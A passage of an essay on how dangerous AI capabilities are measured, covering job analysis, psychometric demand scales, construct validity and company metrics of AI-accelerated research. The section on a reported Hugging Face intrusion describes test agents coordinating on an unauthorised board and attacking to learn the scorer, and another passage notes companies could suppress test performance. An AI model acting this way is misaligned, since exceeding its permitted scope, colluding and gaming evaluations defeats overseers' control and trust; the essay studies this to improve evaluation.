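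For example, suppose a virologist and a model are equally skilled at working out why experiments fail. The virologist gets 60% both on questions based on published guides and on questions based on photographs. The model, which has read the guides but is bad with photographs, gets 90% and 30%. If half the questions come from each group, both score 60%. If 80% come from the guides, the virologist still scores 60%, but the model scores 78% and appears to be the better troubleshooter.

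Researchers can also mistake a coincidence for a human trait. On one personality test scored from 1 to 5, people's average trait scores range from 2.89 to 3.66. Some questions on such tests are scored in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to every question can end up near the middle. Someone who compared only the averages might conclude that the model had a human-like personality. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to use designs in which a false claim would probably fail.

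To check for measurement invariance, researchers can compare loadings estimated separately for people and for models. But they need a representative sample of models, and it isn't clear what that would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a handful of originals and so aren't independent samples. Sühr and colleagues add that researchers haven't agreed on whether a model counts as one individual or as a population of the characters it can play.

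The problem can also arise between two models. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. An improvement of ten percentage points in law adds about 176 correct answers, while the same improvement in chemistry adds about 30. Training a model on legal questions would raise its average, but Sühr and colleagues consider it absurd to say that this raises its general intelligence.

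This problem has little effect on a claim such as "the model finds the fault in 60% of cases from this family", which doesn't attribute any human trait to the model. It does much more damage to inferences from comparisons with experts. A person who outperforms 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions can probably run a virology laboratory, because in people those abilities go together. The same result for o3 is weaker evidence of other abilities. A capability threshold set at "expert level" has the same weakness.

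Evaluators still need human comparisons, because they can't judge how much a model adds without knowing what people can do without it. As a compromise, Phillip Ackerman suggests adapting occupational licensing tests, especially those that combine questions with a practical demonstration. He warns that these tests separate competent people from incompetent ones well but rank those who pass poorly, so evaluators would need to add harder material.

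### How psychologists analyse jobs that don't exist yet

Personnel psychologists have faced a milder version of this problem. In the 1990s, some writers announced "the end of the job" because technology and teamwork were changing people's responsibilities quickly. Others thought work was changing gradually, as the National Research Council noted in *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999). Sanchez and Levine (2001), in *The analysis of work in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries*, doubted that jobs would disappear but preferred the term "work analysis" because the boundaries between jobs were blurring.

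Ordinary job analysis assumes that somebody already does the job and that it will stay much the same. In 1989, Schneider and Konz proposed a procedure called strategic job analysis for cases where this isn't true. Singh describes its eight steps in *Job analysis for a changing workplace*. The first six amount to ordinary job analysis. In the seventh, workers, managers and technical experts meet to discuss how the job is likely to change. In the eighth, the analyst revises the tasks and abilities accordingly.

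Suppose the swimming pool plans to install underwater cameras that sound an alarm when someone stops moving. The experts might predict that lifeguards will spend less time scanning the water and more time deciding whether an alarm is real. The psychologist would then give less weight to sustained attention and add a test of quick judgement. If the experts' prediction were wrong, the revised set of tests could be worse than the old one.

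Schneider and Konz left several questions open, including whether experts can predict such changes, who predicts them best, and whether the method works for a job that doesn't exist yet. *Future-Oriented Job Analysis* (Landis, Fogli and Goldberg, 1998) describes a similar approach used for newly created entry-level positions at a large insurance company. For jobs that are entirely new or changing very fast, Singh recommends that experts predict broad kinds of behaviour instead of specific tasks, and that employers look for broad knowledge and lasting abilities.

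Sanchez and Levine suggest giving experts a concrete scenario. Air traffic controllers, for instance, were moving some of their work from the tower's windows to screens in a dark room. Experts could look at the tasks that had already moved and imagine doing the rest the same way. Sanchez and Levine insist that researchers check over time whether such predictions were right.

Evaluators could use several of these ideas:

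- They could ask experts how an attack would change if the attacker had next year's AI tools. The biothreat framework instead asked for requirements likely to hold for five years.
- They could write down predictions, such as "novices with a model will get stuck at this step", and check them in the next harmless laboratory trial.
- They could rely more on records. Sanchez and Levine complained that analysts were asking workers how often they did a task when a computer had already counted. AI agents can leave very detailed logs, so evaluators can see what the agents did.

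Singh's advice to use broader targets is riskier. A target such as "laboratory skill" is more likely to stay relevant when methods change, but it is as vague as a competency like "communication".

The insurance company could decide what its new positions would involve, and it knew that the people who filled them would have ordinary human abilities. Evaluators have a harder task, because no organisation decides what attackers will do with a model, and the model's abilities are part of what the evaluation is meant to measure.

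### Giving the model a job in AI research

An evaluator can sometimes get around the lack of a fixed role by choosing a job and testing the model for it. This approach probably suits AI research best. The feared outcome is AI progress too fast for people to oversee, and developers are already giving their models the role of AI researcher. Developers also know the work, employ the people who do it and can read the logs.

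O*NET's closest occupation to AI research includes the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which Epoch AI, a research organisation, considers far too vague for tracking automation. So Epoch developed its own list, with six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

OpenAI used this list to classify what its coding agents produce. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that every category grew between January and August, but that high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday by the research staff, though an agent can run for eight hours without achieving much.

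OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This definition describes a capability but doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, but readers could take the term to mean either a system that works alone for days or one that needs a supervisor nearby.

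Anthropic reported a different measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. This share describes how the company divides its work, and it could rise because Claude improved, because staff trusted it more, or because the mix of work changed. Suppose a company does 100 research tasks a week and its model leads five. Agents then make small experiments so easy to run that the company adds 30 more, all led by the model. The model's share rises to 35 of 130 tasks, or about 27%, although people still lead the 95 tasks they led before. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

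Its third measure concerns the effect on progress. Anthropic looked for a sustained twofold acceleration and, as of September 2026, had not found one.

| Measure | What it describes | Result in 2026 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated research intern | What a system can do | Reached by September | Some successes depend on human help |
| Share of research work that Claude leads | How people and the model divide the work | 26% in August | Adding easy tasks raises the share |
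| Sustained twofold acceleration | The effect on progress | Not found in September | It may appear only after the danger has begun |

These results are compatible because a system can do several days of research without leading most of a company's work, and it can lead a quarter of the work without making progress twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become bottlenecks, and says computing power also limits progress.

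Growth in code output can differ widely from growth in research output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. He says that others at METR disagree.

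Even if Kwa is right, progress needn't have doubled. Suppose, for illustration, that progress depends equally on researchers' work and computing power, so that:

progress = √(research work × computing power)

If researchers get 2.5 times as much done with the same computing power, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast. They would have to get four times as much done to double the pace.

Acceleration is the measure closest to the feared outcome, but it is a poor early warning. A company can't confirm that a doubling is sustained until it has lasted a while, and by then people may already be struggling to keep up. Measures of capability and of how the work is divided are further from the outcome but should change sooner. METR (2026) made the related criticism that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also thought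 the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

A measure of acceleration also has to cover the whole company. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. Someone who looked only at Astra would have greatly overestimated how much the restriction reduced the company's training and experiments.

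All these figures come from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence must come from inside the companies. This seems right, but the companies choose which measures to publish. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* judged in January 2026 that the evidence was not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that outsiders depended on patchy, voluntary disclosures. The companies have published more since then, but disclosure is still largely voluntary.

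Specifying a role for the system determines which work to examine, but evaluators still have to choose whether to measure what the model can do, what people let it do, or what difference it makes. A threshold that mentions only "automating AI research" could refer to any of the three.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a hard case for choosing targets by role. The OpenAI agents involved had the very narrow role of taking a cybersecurity test. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked.

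Large-scale coordination among agents is not one of the main categories in the developers' frameworks, the four risks named in the EU code, or the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023. Some of the categories cover parts of what happened. The break-in was a cyberattack, and "misalignment" and "loss of control" are broad enough to include agents that ignore the limits of a test. But an evaluator who wrote one test for each heading would have had no particular reason to test whether hundreds of agents could organise themselves.

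The lists could be defended on the grounds that coordination, like general coding skill, contributes to many kinds of harm but is not a separate danger. Even if so, a cybersecurity evaluation would still need to test groups of agents as well as single ones.

The published numbers show that many agents took part, but not how much their coordination mattered. Perhaps one agent could have broken in alone. Evaluators could investigate this in a simulated network by comparing a single agent with groups of ten and a hundred, all with the same total computing power. They could let some groups communicate but not others. If the groups that communicate do much better, it would be worth testing coordination separately.

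The incident is also a problem for the argument that a threat model supplies the role, because this attack had no malicious user on whom to base a threat model. Job analysis wouldn't have helped much either, since an analyst listing the tasks involved in sitting an exam wouldn't think to include organising 700 other candidates. Evaluators can now add coordination to their lists, and probably should, but that protects people only against a repeat of this kind of attack.

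After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and expanded its monitoring. Such measures can work even against abilities nobody has thought to list. Evaluators can apply the same idea to the tests by recording everything the agents do, including actions that don't affect the score. The most important thing to notice was the agents' message board, which had nothing to do with the score.

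## General abilities as an alternative target

Nobody can list every role that someone might give a model, but many of those roles may require the same abilities. For example, working out why a cell culture died, finding a flaw in a program and planning a fraud all involve reasoning from incomplete evidence. If evaluators could measure such abilities once, and rate how much of each a dangerous task demands, they could predict a model's success at that task without writing a new test for it.

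Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this case in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*. They pointed out that users can always invent a task that nobody has tested. BIG-Bench has more than 200 tasks, including some in biology and medicine, but it can't show how well a model would do as a general medical assistant, because that job involves too many different situations. When psychologists test people, they deal with this problem by measuring constructs such as cognitive ability, which helps predict academic grades. Wang and colleagues wanted evaluators to do the same for AI in three stages: identify the constructs, write questions that depend on those constructs and little else, and check that the scores are consistent and predict outcomes people care about.

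Wang and colleagues made an exception for narrow purposes, and thought it reasonable to test a system on driving if the goal is for it to drive a car. A developer with one detailed threat model should likewise test the steps directly where it can. Measuring general abilities would be more useful for threat models that nobody has written yet. Wang and colleagues thought that someone who knew a system was excellent at communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving could confidently predict how it would do even in medical practices that don't exist yet. However, their evidence that constructs predict outcomes came from studies of people.

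### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed a method for making such predictions about AI in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They first rate tasks, independently of how any model performs on them. Each of their 18 rubrics rates one demand that a task can make, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people think. Five cover knowledge, including knowledge of the natural sciences. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more ability. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess, so a question with four options gets 75%.

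A task's level refers to how many people could do it. In the supplement to the version that *Nature* published under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that a task is at level L if a sample of 10ᴸ people has about a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. Roughly three people in 1,000 could do a task at level 3, and three in 100,000 could do one at level 5. Raters estimate a question's level by comparing it with the examples in the rubric, not by testing it on that many people.

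GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample of these questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

These ratings are useful even before a model takes a test. They suggest that a civil service exam, which its creators describe as a test of logical reasoning, also demands several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time contain hardly any difficult questions. An evaluator could use the ratings to check whether a dangerous-capability test demands abilities it isn't meant to measure (construct-irrelevant variance) or misses part of what it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation).

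### From success curve to ability

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and measured each model's success rate at each level of each demand. For level 4 of natural science knowledge, for example, they used only questions rated 4 for that demand and no higher than 4 for any other. This makes it less likely that a model failed mainly because of another demand. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rates on a demand and defined its ability on that demand as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

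A standard formula for such a curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the task's demand, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. If a = 2, the model has a 50% chance of success when the demand equals its ability and about a 12% chance when the demand is one level higher.

| Demand compared with ability | Success if a = 2 | Success if a = 0.5 |
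|---|---|---|
| Two levels lower | 98% | 73% |
| One level lower | 88% | 62% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| One level higher | 12% | 38% |
| Two levels higher | 2% | 27% |

An ability measured this way should change less than an average score when testers change the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the selected natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If testers had included each level 5 question 500 times, its average score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

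The 50% mark is convenient for comparing models, but it is a poor safety limit. A model with an ability of 4 and a slope of 2 would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts at a level 5 task. For its chance of success on a single attempt to fall to 1%, the demand would have to exceed its ability by about 2.3 levels. With a slope of 0.5, the gap would have to be about nine levels, which is more than the whole scale. Zhou and colleagues found that slopes do differ, with steep curves for attention and much flatter ones for knowledge of the social sciences. A developer who wants to reassure people therefore has to report the slope as well as the ability.

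### How accurate are the predictions?

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict which questions the model would get right, using only each question's 19 ratings. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One relied on a numerical summary of the words, and the other was a small, fine-tuned Llama model.

The table gives the probability that each method predicts a higher chance of success for a question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does giving every question the model's average success rate. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones.

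| What the predictor has to predict | 19 ratings | Summary of words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from tasks it has seen | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings predict success no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they do better on unfamiliar ones. Their predicted probabilities are also closer to the actual success rates. On new benchmarks, the average gap was about four percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the alternatives. This is good evidence that general demands carry over from one kind of test to another.

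Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, describes the results more favourably than the 2025 paper does. It reports about 88% accuracy in predictions for models such as GPT-4o, including on unfamiliar tasks. The paper's figure of 0.88 for GPT-4o is for new questions from familiar tasks, and it measures how well the method ranks questions rather than the share of predictions that are correct. The equivalent figures are 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

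The results are less encouraging for the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, whose figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly due to a shortage of very difficult questions, since o1 got 84% of the whole collection right. The weakness is important because dangerous-capability evaluators mostly want to know what the strongest models can do on unfamiliar tasks. Models have also improved a lot since o1.

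Such models also make the ability estimates less reliable. If a model still succeeds fairly often at level 5, the questions can't be used to find where its success rate falls to 50%. The fitting procedure assumes that every model fails at level 20 and gives this assumption half the total weight. An ability estimate of 6 or 7 therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Zhou and colleagues plan to add harder questions and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

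Good predictions also don't show that models have 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues expected the ratings for unusualness, length and guessability to account for an important part of the predictable differences, and found that six ratings predicted about as well as the full set. This may not matter for prediction, but anyone claiming that a model has "logical reasoning at level 5" needs evidence for that particular ability.

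### Finding abilities in the scores

Zhou and colleagues chose their abilities before looking at any results, whereas factor analysis starts from the results. A researcher collects many models' scores on many tests, looks at which scores rise and fall together, and calculates a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the pattern. She then names the factors.

The factors can change when the sample of models changes. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac later found only one general factor. Zhou and colleagues think the difference in models is the most likely explanation, although only a few months separated the studies. If a developer set a capability threshold at a certain score on a "reasoning" factor, an unchanged model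 could cross it because other companies had released new models.

Differences in model size cause another problem. If a researcher tested children aged five to 15 on reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball, the scores would rise together, and the main factor would largely reflect age. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, that model size has a similar effect. Larger models do better on almost everything, so a factor that researchers call "reasoning" may reflect little more than the number of parameters.

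Computer scientists have a method that starts from size. Scaling laws predict performance from a model's size and training, and a newer version replaces size with a few numbers that summarise the model's benchmark scores. Kearns objects that this version ignores measurement error. If some of the answers leaked into a model's training data, for example, the method can treat the extra marks as part of its capability. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, separates the influences:

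capability = effect of size + other differences between models

benchmark score = effect of capabilities + measurement error

Kearns fitted his own model, ordinary factor analysis and a scaling-law method to results from a public leaderboard. His model fitted the data better than factor analysis, after allowing for its complexity, and no longer produced one dominant factor that tracked the size of the AI models. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the scaling-law method did.

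The structured capabilities model would be hard to use on the systems that matter most for safety because it relies on model size, which developers often keep secret. Zhou and colleagues could list no parameter count for GPT-4o or o1. Size also doesn't explain some of the improvement in recent models. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on logic than their size would suggest, so a model of capability would need to include the effect of this reasoning separately.

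Demand scales don't need a sample of models, because each model's curve uses only that model's answers. They still depend on the sample of questions. If nearly every question that demands a lot of logic also demands a lot of knowledge, the curve for logic will partly reflect knowledge. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want more questions that make only one or two demands.

### Matching abilities to jobs

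Prunty and colleagues used a similar method to judge which AI systems suit which kinds of work. They had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate almost 20,000 test questions on how much they required each of 18 abilities. The models' ratings differed so much on two abilities that the researchers dropped them. One was prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, which a long laboratory project would require. The researchers merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because questions that required one ability often required others too.

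To find out what jobs require, researchers surveyed employees in six areas of work, from warehouses to programming, and kept 410 responses. Each respondent chose the five most important of 18 activities, such as solving problems or building rapport. For each activity, respondents designed an imaginary "robot helper" by picking its five most essential abilities and dividing 100 points among them. A system's suitability for an activity was the average of its ability scores, weighted by these points.

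The six AI systems, all from Google or OpenAI, had similar strengths and weaknesses. They were generally best at factual knowledge, language and social understanding. They were worst at planning, reasoning about how to use things, and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, and the ranking of the others changed little between activities. Employees gave most of their points to the same few abilities whatever the activity, so the profiles were little more useful than a single overall score for choosing between these systems.

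The study measured how important each ability is, but not how much of it the work requires. A lifeguard might give swimming 40 points out of 100, but the pool's manager wouldn't know whether a lifeguard has to swim 25 metres or ten kilometres. Prunty and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to choose which systems to try out, not as a prediction that a system will succeed. They did not compare the suitability scores with how well the systems did at real work.

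The test of whether the method could recover known abilities used only 20 simulated systems, whose answers followed the same assumptions as the analysis. No question reached level 5 on any of the eight dimensions, yet five of the six systems received estimates of about 5.7 to 6.3 for factual knowledge, well above the levels the questions could test directly.

Predictions for dangerous tasks would depend heavily on how a model's abilities are assumed to combine. Suppose a task requires level 4 in both planning and knowledge, and a model is at level 2 in planning and level 6 in knowledge. If its knowledge can make up for its poor planning, the average of the two gaps is zero and it has a 50% chance of success. If its weakest ability decides the outcome, it has only a 12% chance, assuming a slope of 1. The rule that Prunty and colleagues chose gives about 21%. They picked it because it worked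 best overall on the simulated systems, and they left open whether real tasks follow it.

### Rare facts and practical skill

A dangerous project may depend on one fact that few people know, such as an unpublished trick for keeping a fragile culture alive. A model's general abilities are a poor predictor of whether it knows such a fact. A fact known to three people on Earth would be at about level 10 by the definition of the levels, even though anyone could use it once they heard it. A model might know it anyway because one of the three mentioned it in an email that ended up in the training data.

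The formula gives a probability, which can be accurate across a large group of tasks without showing whether a model will succeed at a particular one. With a slope of 2, a model whose ability is one level above the demand might know 88% of a large collection of similar facts, but the one that matters could be in the other 12%. The rating for unusualness helps a little, because it lowers the predicted chance of success on things that seldom appear in print, but it can't show what was in a particular model's training data.

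The knowledge scales are also broad. The natural science scale covers virology, astronomy and ecology. A developer that removed virology papers from the training data could produce a model with a high natural science score but little knowledge of virology. Training a weaker model only on virology could produce a low score despite detailed knowledge of the subject. Evaluators who expect either kind of training have to test the specialised knowledge directly.

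The scales cover practical laboratory skill only partly. Diagnosing a failed procedure requires picking out the relevant details and reasoning about causes, and the rubrics cover both. But the first version covers only text, while most questions in SecureBio's virology test include an image. The scales also measure the model alone, so they don't measure whether a novice will carry out the model's advice properly.

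Measuring general abilities could help predict whether a model would be a good adviser, but the questions that Zhou and colleagues collected rarely require the abilities an adviser needs, such as explaining things clearly. Their results on understanding other minds come from only about 300 questions.

The evidence for these methods comes from ordinary tasks. Zhou and colleagues used questions from professional exams, mathematics, chemistry and medical calculations, among others, while Prunty and colleagues studied ordinary jobs. Zhou and colleagues call adding "safety" demands a promising direction for future work. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a secondary author of Zhou and colleagues' paper is hopeful about extending the scales to propensities, but warns that this enthusiasm may be biased.

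A first test on hazardous subjects could take fairly little work. Evaluators could rate the questions in an existing virology test, use models' results on ordinary benchmarks to predict which questions each model would get right, and compare the predictions with the actual results. The predictions would have to be more accurate than guesses based on each model's overall score, since newer models do better on almost everything.

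### What evaluators would gain and lose

General scales could supply the list of attributes that the biothreat framework lacks. Experts could describe a new production method, raters could estimate its demands, and evaluators could compare those demands with the abilities of every model already profiled. In Zhou and colleagues' study, training the predictor for one model took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a specialised chip for the fine-tuned Llama.

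The scales can also help explain why a model fails. If an agent kept losing track of its laboratory samples, a low score for object permanence would suggest both the cause and a possible fix. Prunty and colleagues tested models without extra tools, and they acknowledge that software for tracking what is happening in the background could largely replace object permanence.

The main drawback of measuring general abilities is that they are not directly connected to harm. Tests of these abilities can help show that a model could do a step in a dangerous project, but not that this would make serious harm more likely. Logical reasoning, like general coding skill, is too broad to show that. A capability threshold based on logical reasoning alone would restrict very capable models even if no one could explain how they would cause a disaster.

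Ratings of the abilities a task requires may also reflect how people do the task rather than how a model would. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning but AI systems often succeed by matching patterns. A model with a low planning score could therefore succeed at a dangerous task rated as requiring a lot of planning.

Evaluators could get most of the benefit by using the scales to decide what to test next. They could compare a new model's abilities with the rated demands of several hundred steps from different threat models, and prioritize the steps that have newly come within reach. If the scales predict success at a likely bottleneck, evaluators should test that step directly or use a harmless substitute. If the scales predict failure, they could reasonably postpone the direct test, provided the ability falls well short of the demand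 and the step doesn't depend on one rare fact.

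## How to check that the right thing is being measured

Suppose the developer has written a test of the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments. Psychologists would collect several kinds of evidence to find out whether the test measures that ability and whether the ability matters:

| Kind of evidence | Question | What would support the virology test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover the construct? | Virologists list the ways experiments fail without seeing the test, and most of those failures turn out to be in it |
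| Convergent | Do scores agree with other measures of the same construct? | Models that do well also do well on a troubleshooting test by another team |
| Discriminant | Do scores differ from measures of other constructs? | Scores are much less closely related to scores on a cybersecurity test |
| Criterion | Do scores predict an outcome that matters? | Novices succeed in the laboratory more often with higher-scoring models |
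| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | Restrictions based on the test hinder attackers more than vaccine researchers |

Content evidence is the easiest to collect, because experts can judge a test before any model takes it. But a high content validity ratio, which measures how many experts call a question essential, doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a set of airline-booking tasks in which agents that did nothing passed 38%. A quick way to find similar faults in the virology test would be to give it to a program that sees the answer options but not the questions.

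The consequences of using a test matter because they can change what its scores mean. An AI company may benefit from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, and SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns that a company could suppress its model's performance on such a test while the underlying capability kept growing. A test that was accurate when researchers used it privately might therefore become less accurate once a regulator adopts it.

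The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the developer responds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model, released in September 2026 in two forms with different levels of safeguards. A false alarm should do less damage to legitimate research if approved biologists can still use the less restricted form.

### Two biology tests and a cybersecurity test

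Suppose the developer gives 20 models three tests: its own virology test, another team's virology test, and a cybersecurity test. Scores on the two virology tests have a correlation of 0.90, which would look like strong convergent evidence on its own, but the cybersecurity scores have a correlation of 0.88 with each virology test.

The cybersecurity scores alone account for about 77% of the variation in scores on the first virology test (0.88² ≈ 0.77). Adding the scores from the second virology test raises this to about 84%, so only about seven percentage points come from something that the virology tests share but the cybersecurity test lacks. Even that could be a common format, such as questions with photographs. The tests therefore provide very little evidence about biology in particular, and most of what they measure could be general ability.

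The difference between 0.90 and 0.88 is also too small to be meaningful. With 20 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.76 to 0.96, and the range is usually wider when models share ancestors or training data, because they aren't independent.

This pattern is plausible. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reports that the scores of 11 older models on a biology benchmark correlated with their general reasoning ability. Such a benchmark may still predict danger well if generally capable models are also the most useful to attackers. But it has probably never been used to compare a biology specialist with a generally capable model, so nobody knows whether its scores would distinguish the two.

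A better check is to change what a model knows about virology and as little else as possible. The developer could train a copy of the model to forget the subject, then repeat all three tests. If both virology scores fall by 30 points and the cybersecurity score falls by two, the virology tests measure something specific to biology. If all three scores fall together, the training may have damaged the model generally, which would make the result hard to interpret.

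### Four accounts of validity

Whether that experiment is essential or only useful depends on what it means for a test to be valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the main accounts of validity.

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its lawful relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called these relations a nomological network. A network for virology troubleshooting might include the claims that the ability rises with knowledge of laboratory methods, has little to do with writing style, and helps novices keep their cells alive. On this account, a test is valid to the extent that its scores fit the network's predictions, so the correlation of 0.88 with cybersecurity is a problem if the network predicted a much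 weaker one.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is stricter. It requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in scores. Someone who accepts this would want the forgetting experiment or something like it, because correlations alone can't establish a cause.

Messick treated validity as a single judgement about how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores. The kinds of evidence in the table and the social effects of the test therefore all contribute to one case. Michael Kane made this approach more practical by asking test developers to set out and defend each inference between the score and the decision. The chain from a virology quiz to a decision about release is an argument of this kind.

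Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models. He thinks Borsboom's is too demanding, since researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, and nothing that clearly corresponds to reasoning. He objects that Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what a construct means. He recommends that researchers draw the network first, build tests of narrow tasks, check whether the scores are related as expected, and then deal with any conflicts.

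Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example. The leading theory of human abilities, Cattell–Horn–Carroll, predicts that good reasoning goes with good working memory. Some studies suggest that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either test could be faulty, or the theory might not apply to models, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature.

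His proposal would be harder to follow for dangerous capabilities. Nobody has a theory of virology troubleshooting as well supported as the theory of human reasoning. Scores on almost everything also tend to rise as models get larger. This makes it easy to confirm a prediction that two abilities go together, but a prediction that they are unrelated will often fail for reasons unrelated to either ability. Revising the network also changes what the construct means, so a developer could keep revising its definition of "expert-level troubleshooting" until its model no longer qualified.

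Freiesleben accepts that Messick's and Kane's ideas will be needed once attention shifts to the legal and ethical implications of scores. That shift has already happened for dangerous capabilities, because companies use the scores to decide what to release. Kane's approach therefore seems the better place to start here, with a network added wherever the argument depends on an abstract construct. A network isn't needed for a claim that the model finds the fault in 60% of cases from a specified family.

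### How often do benchmark designers check?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, investigated how often the designers of language-model benchmarks collect such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword. GPT-4o mini then screened these down to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. The experts answered a long list of questions about how each paper defined its target, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

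| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses a complete real-world task | Under 10% |
| Chooses tasks only because the data were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Chooses tasks partly for that reason | Another 27.0% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Offers some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

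Nearly half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". The 53.4% figure probably overstates good practice, since it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

The sample consists of academic benchmarks, but companies often write their own dangerous-capability tests or buy them from specialists. Those tests might be better, because people with relevant expertise write them for a specific purpose, or worse, because fewer outsiders can see the questions.

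Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing the parts of a complex ability and any extra skills that a benchmark needs. For example, if the virology test requires answers in a rigid format, the developer should check whether the model can produce that format when the question is trivial.

### Testing whatever already has an answer

Easy data can distort a test without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark that reuses the questions can't predict how models handle awkward numbers.

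*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer case in biology. It asks AI agents to propose changes to proteins for 30 harmful purposes, in categories such as drug resistance. Making the proteins to see whether they work would be dangerous, so the researchers look up each proposal in 187,695 measurements from earlier experiments by other scientists. This also avoids the need for another AI model to judge the answers.

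However, they kept a task only if good measurements for it already existed. So the benchmark has six tasks about drug resistance, based on 46,390 measurements, and one about agriculture, based on 1,219. Each measurement covers a single change to a protein, so the benchmark can't score a design that depends on several changes working together. Scientists presumably chose what to measure based on medical interest or practicality, and neither is a good guide to what an attacker would want.

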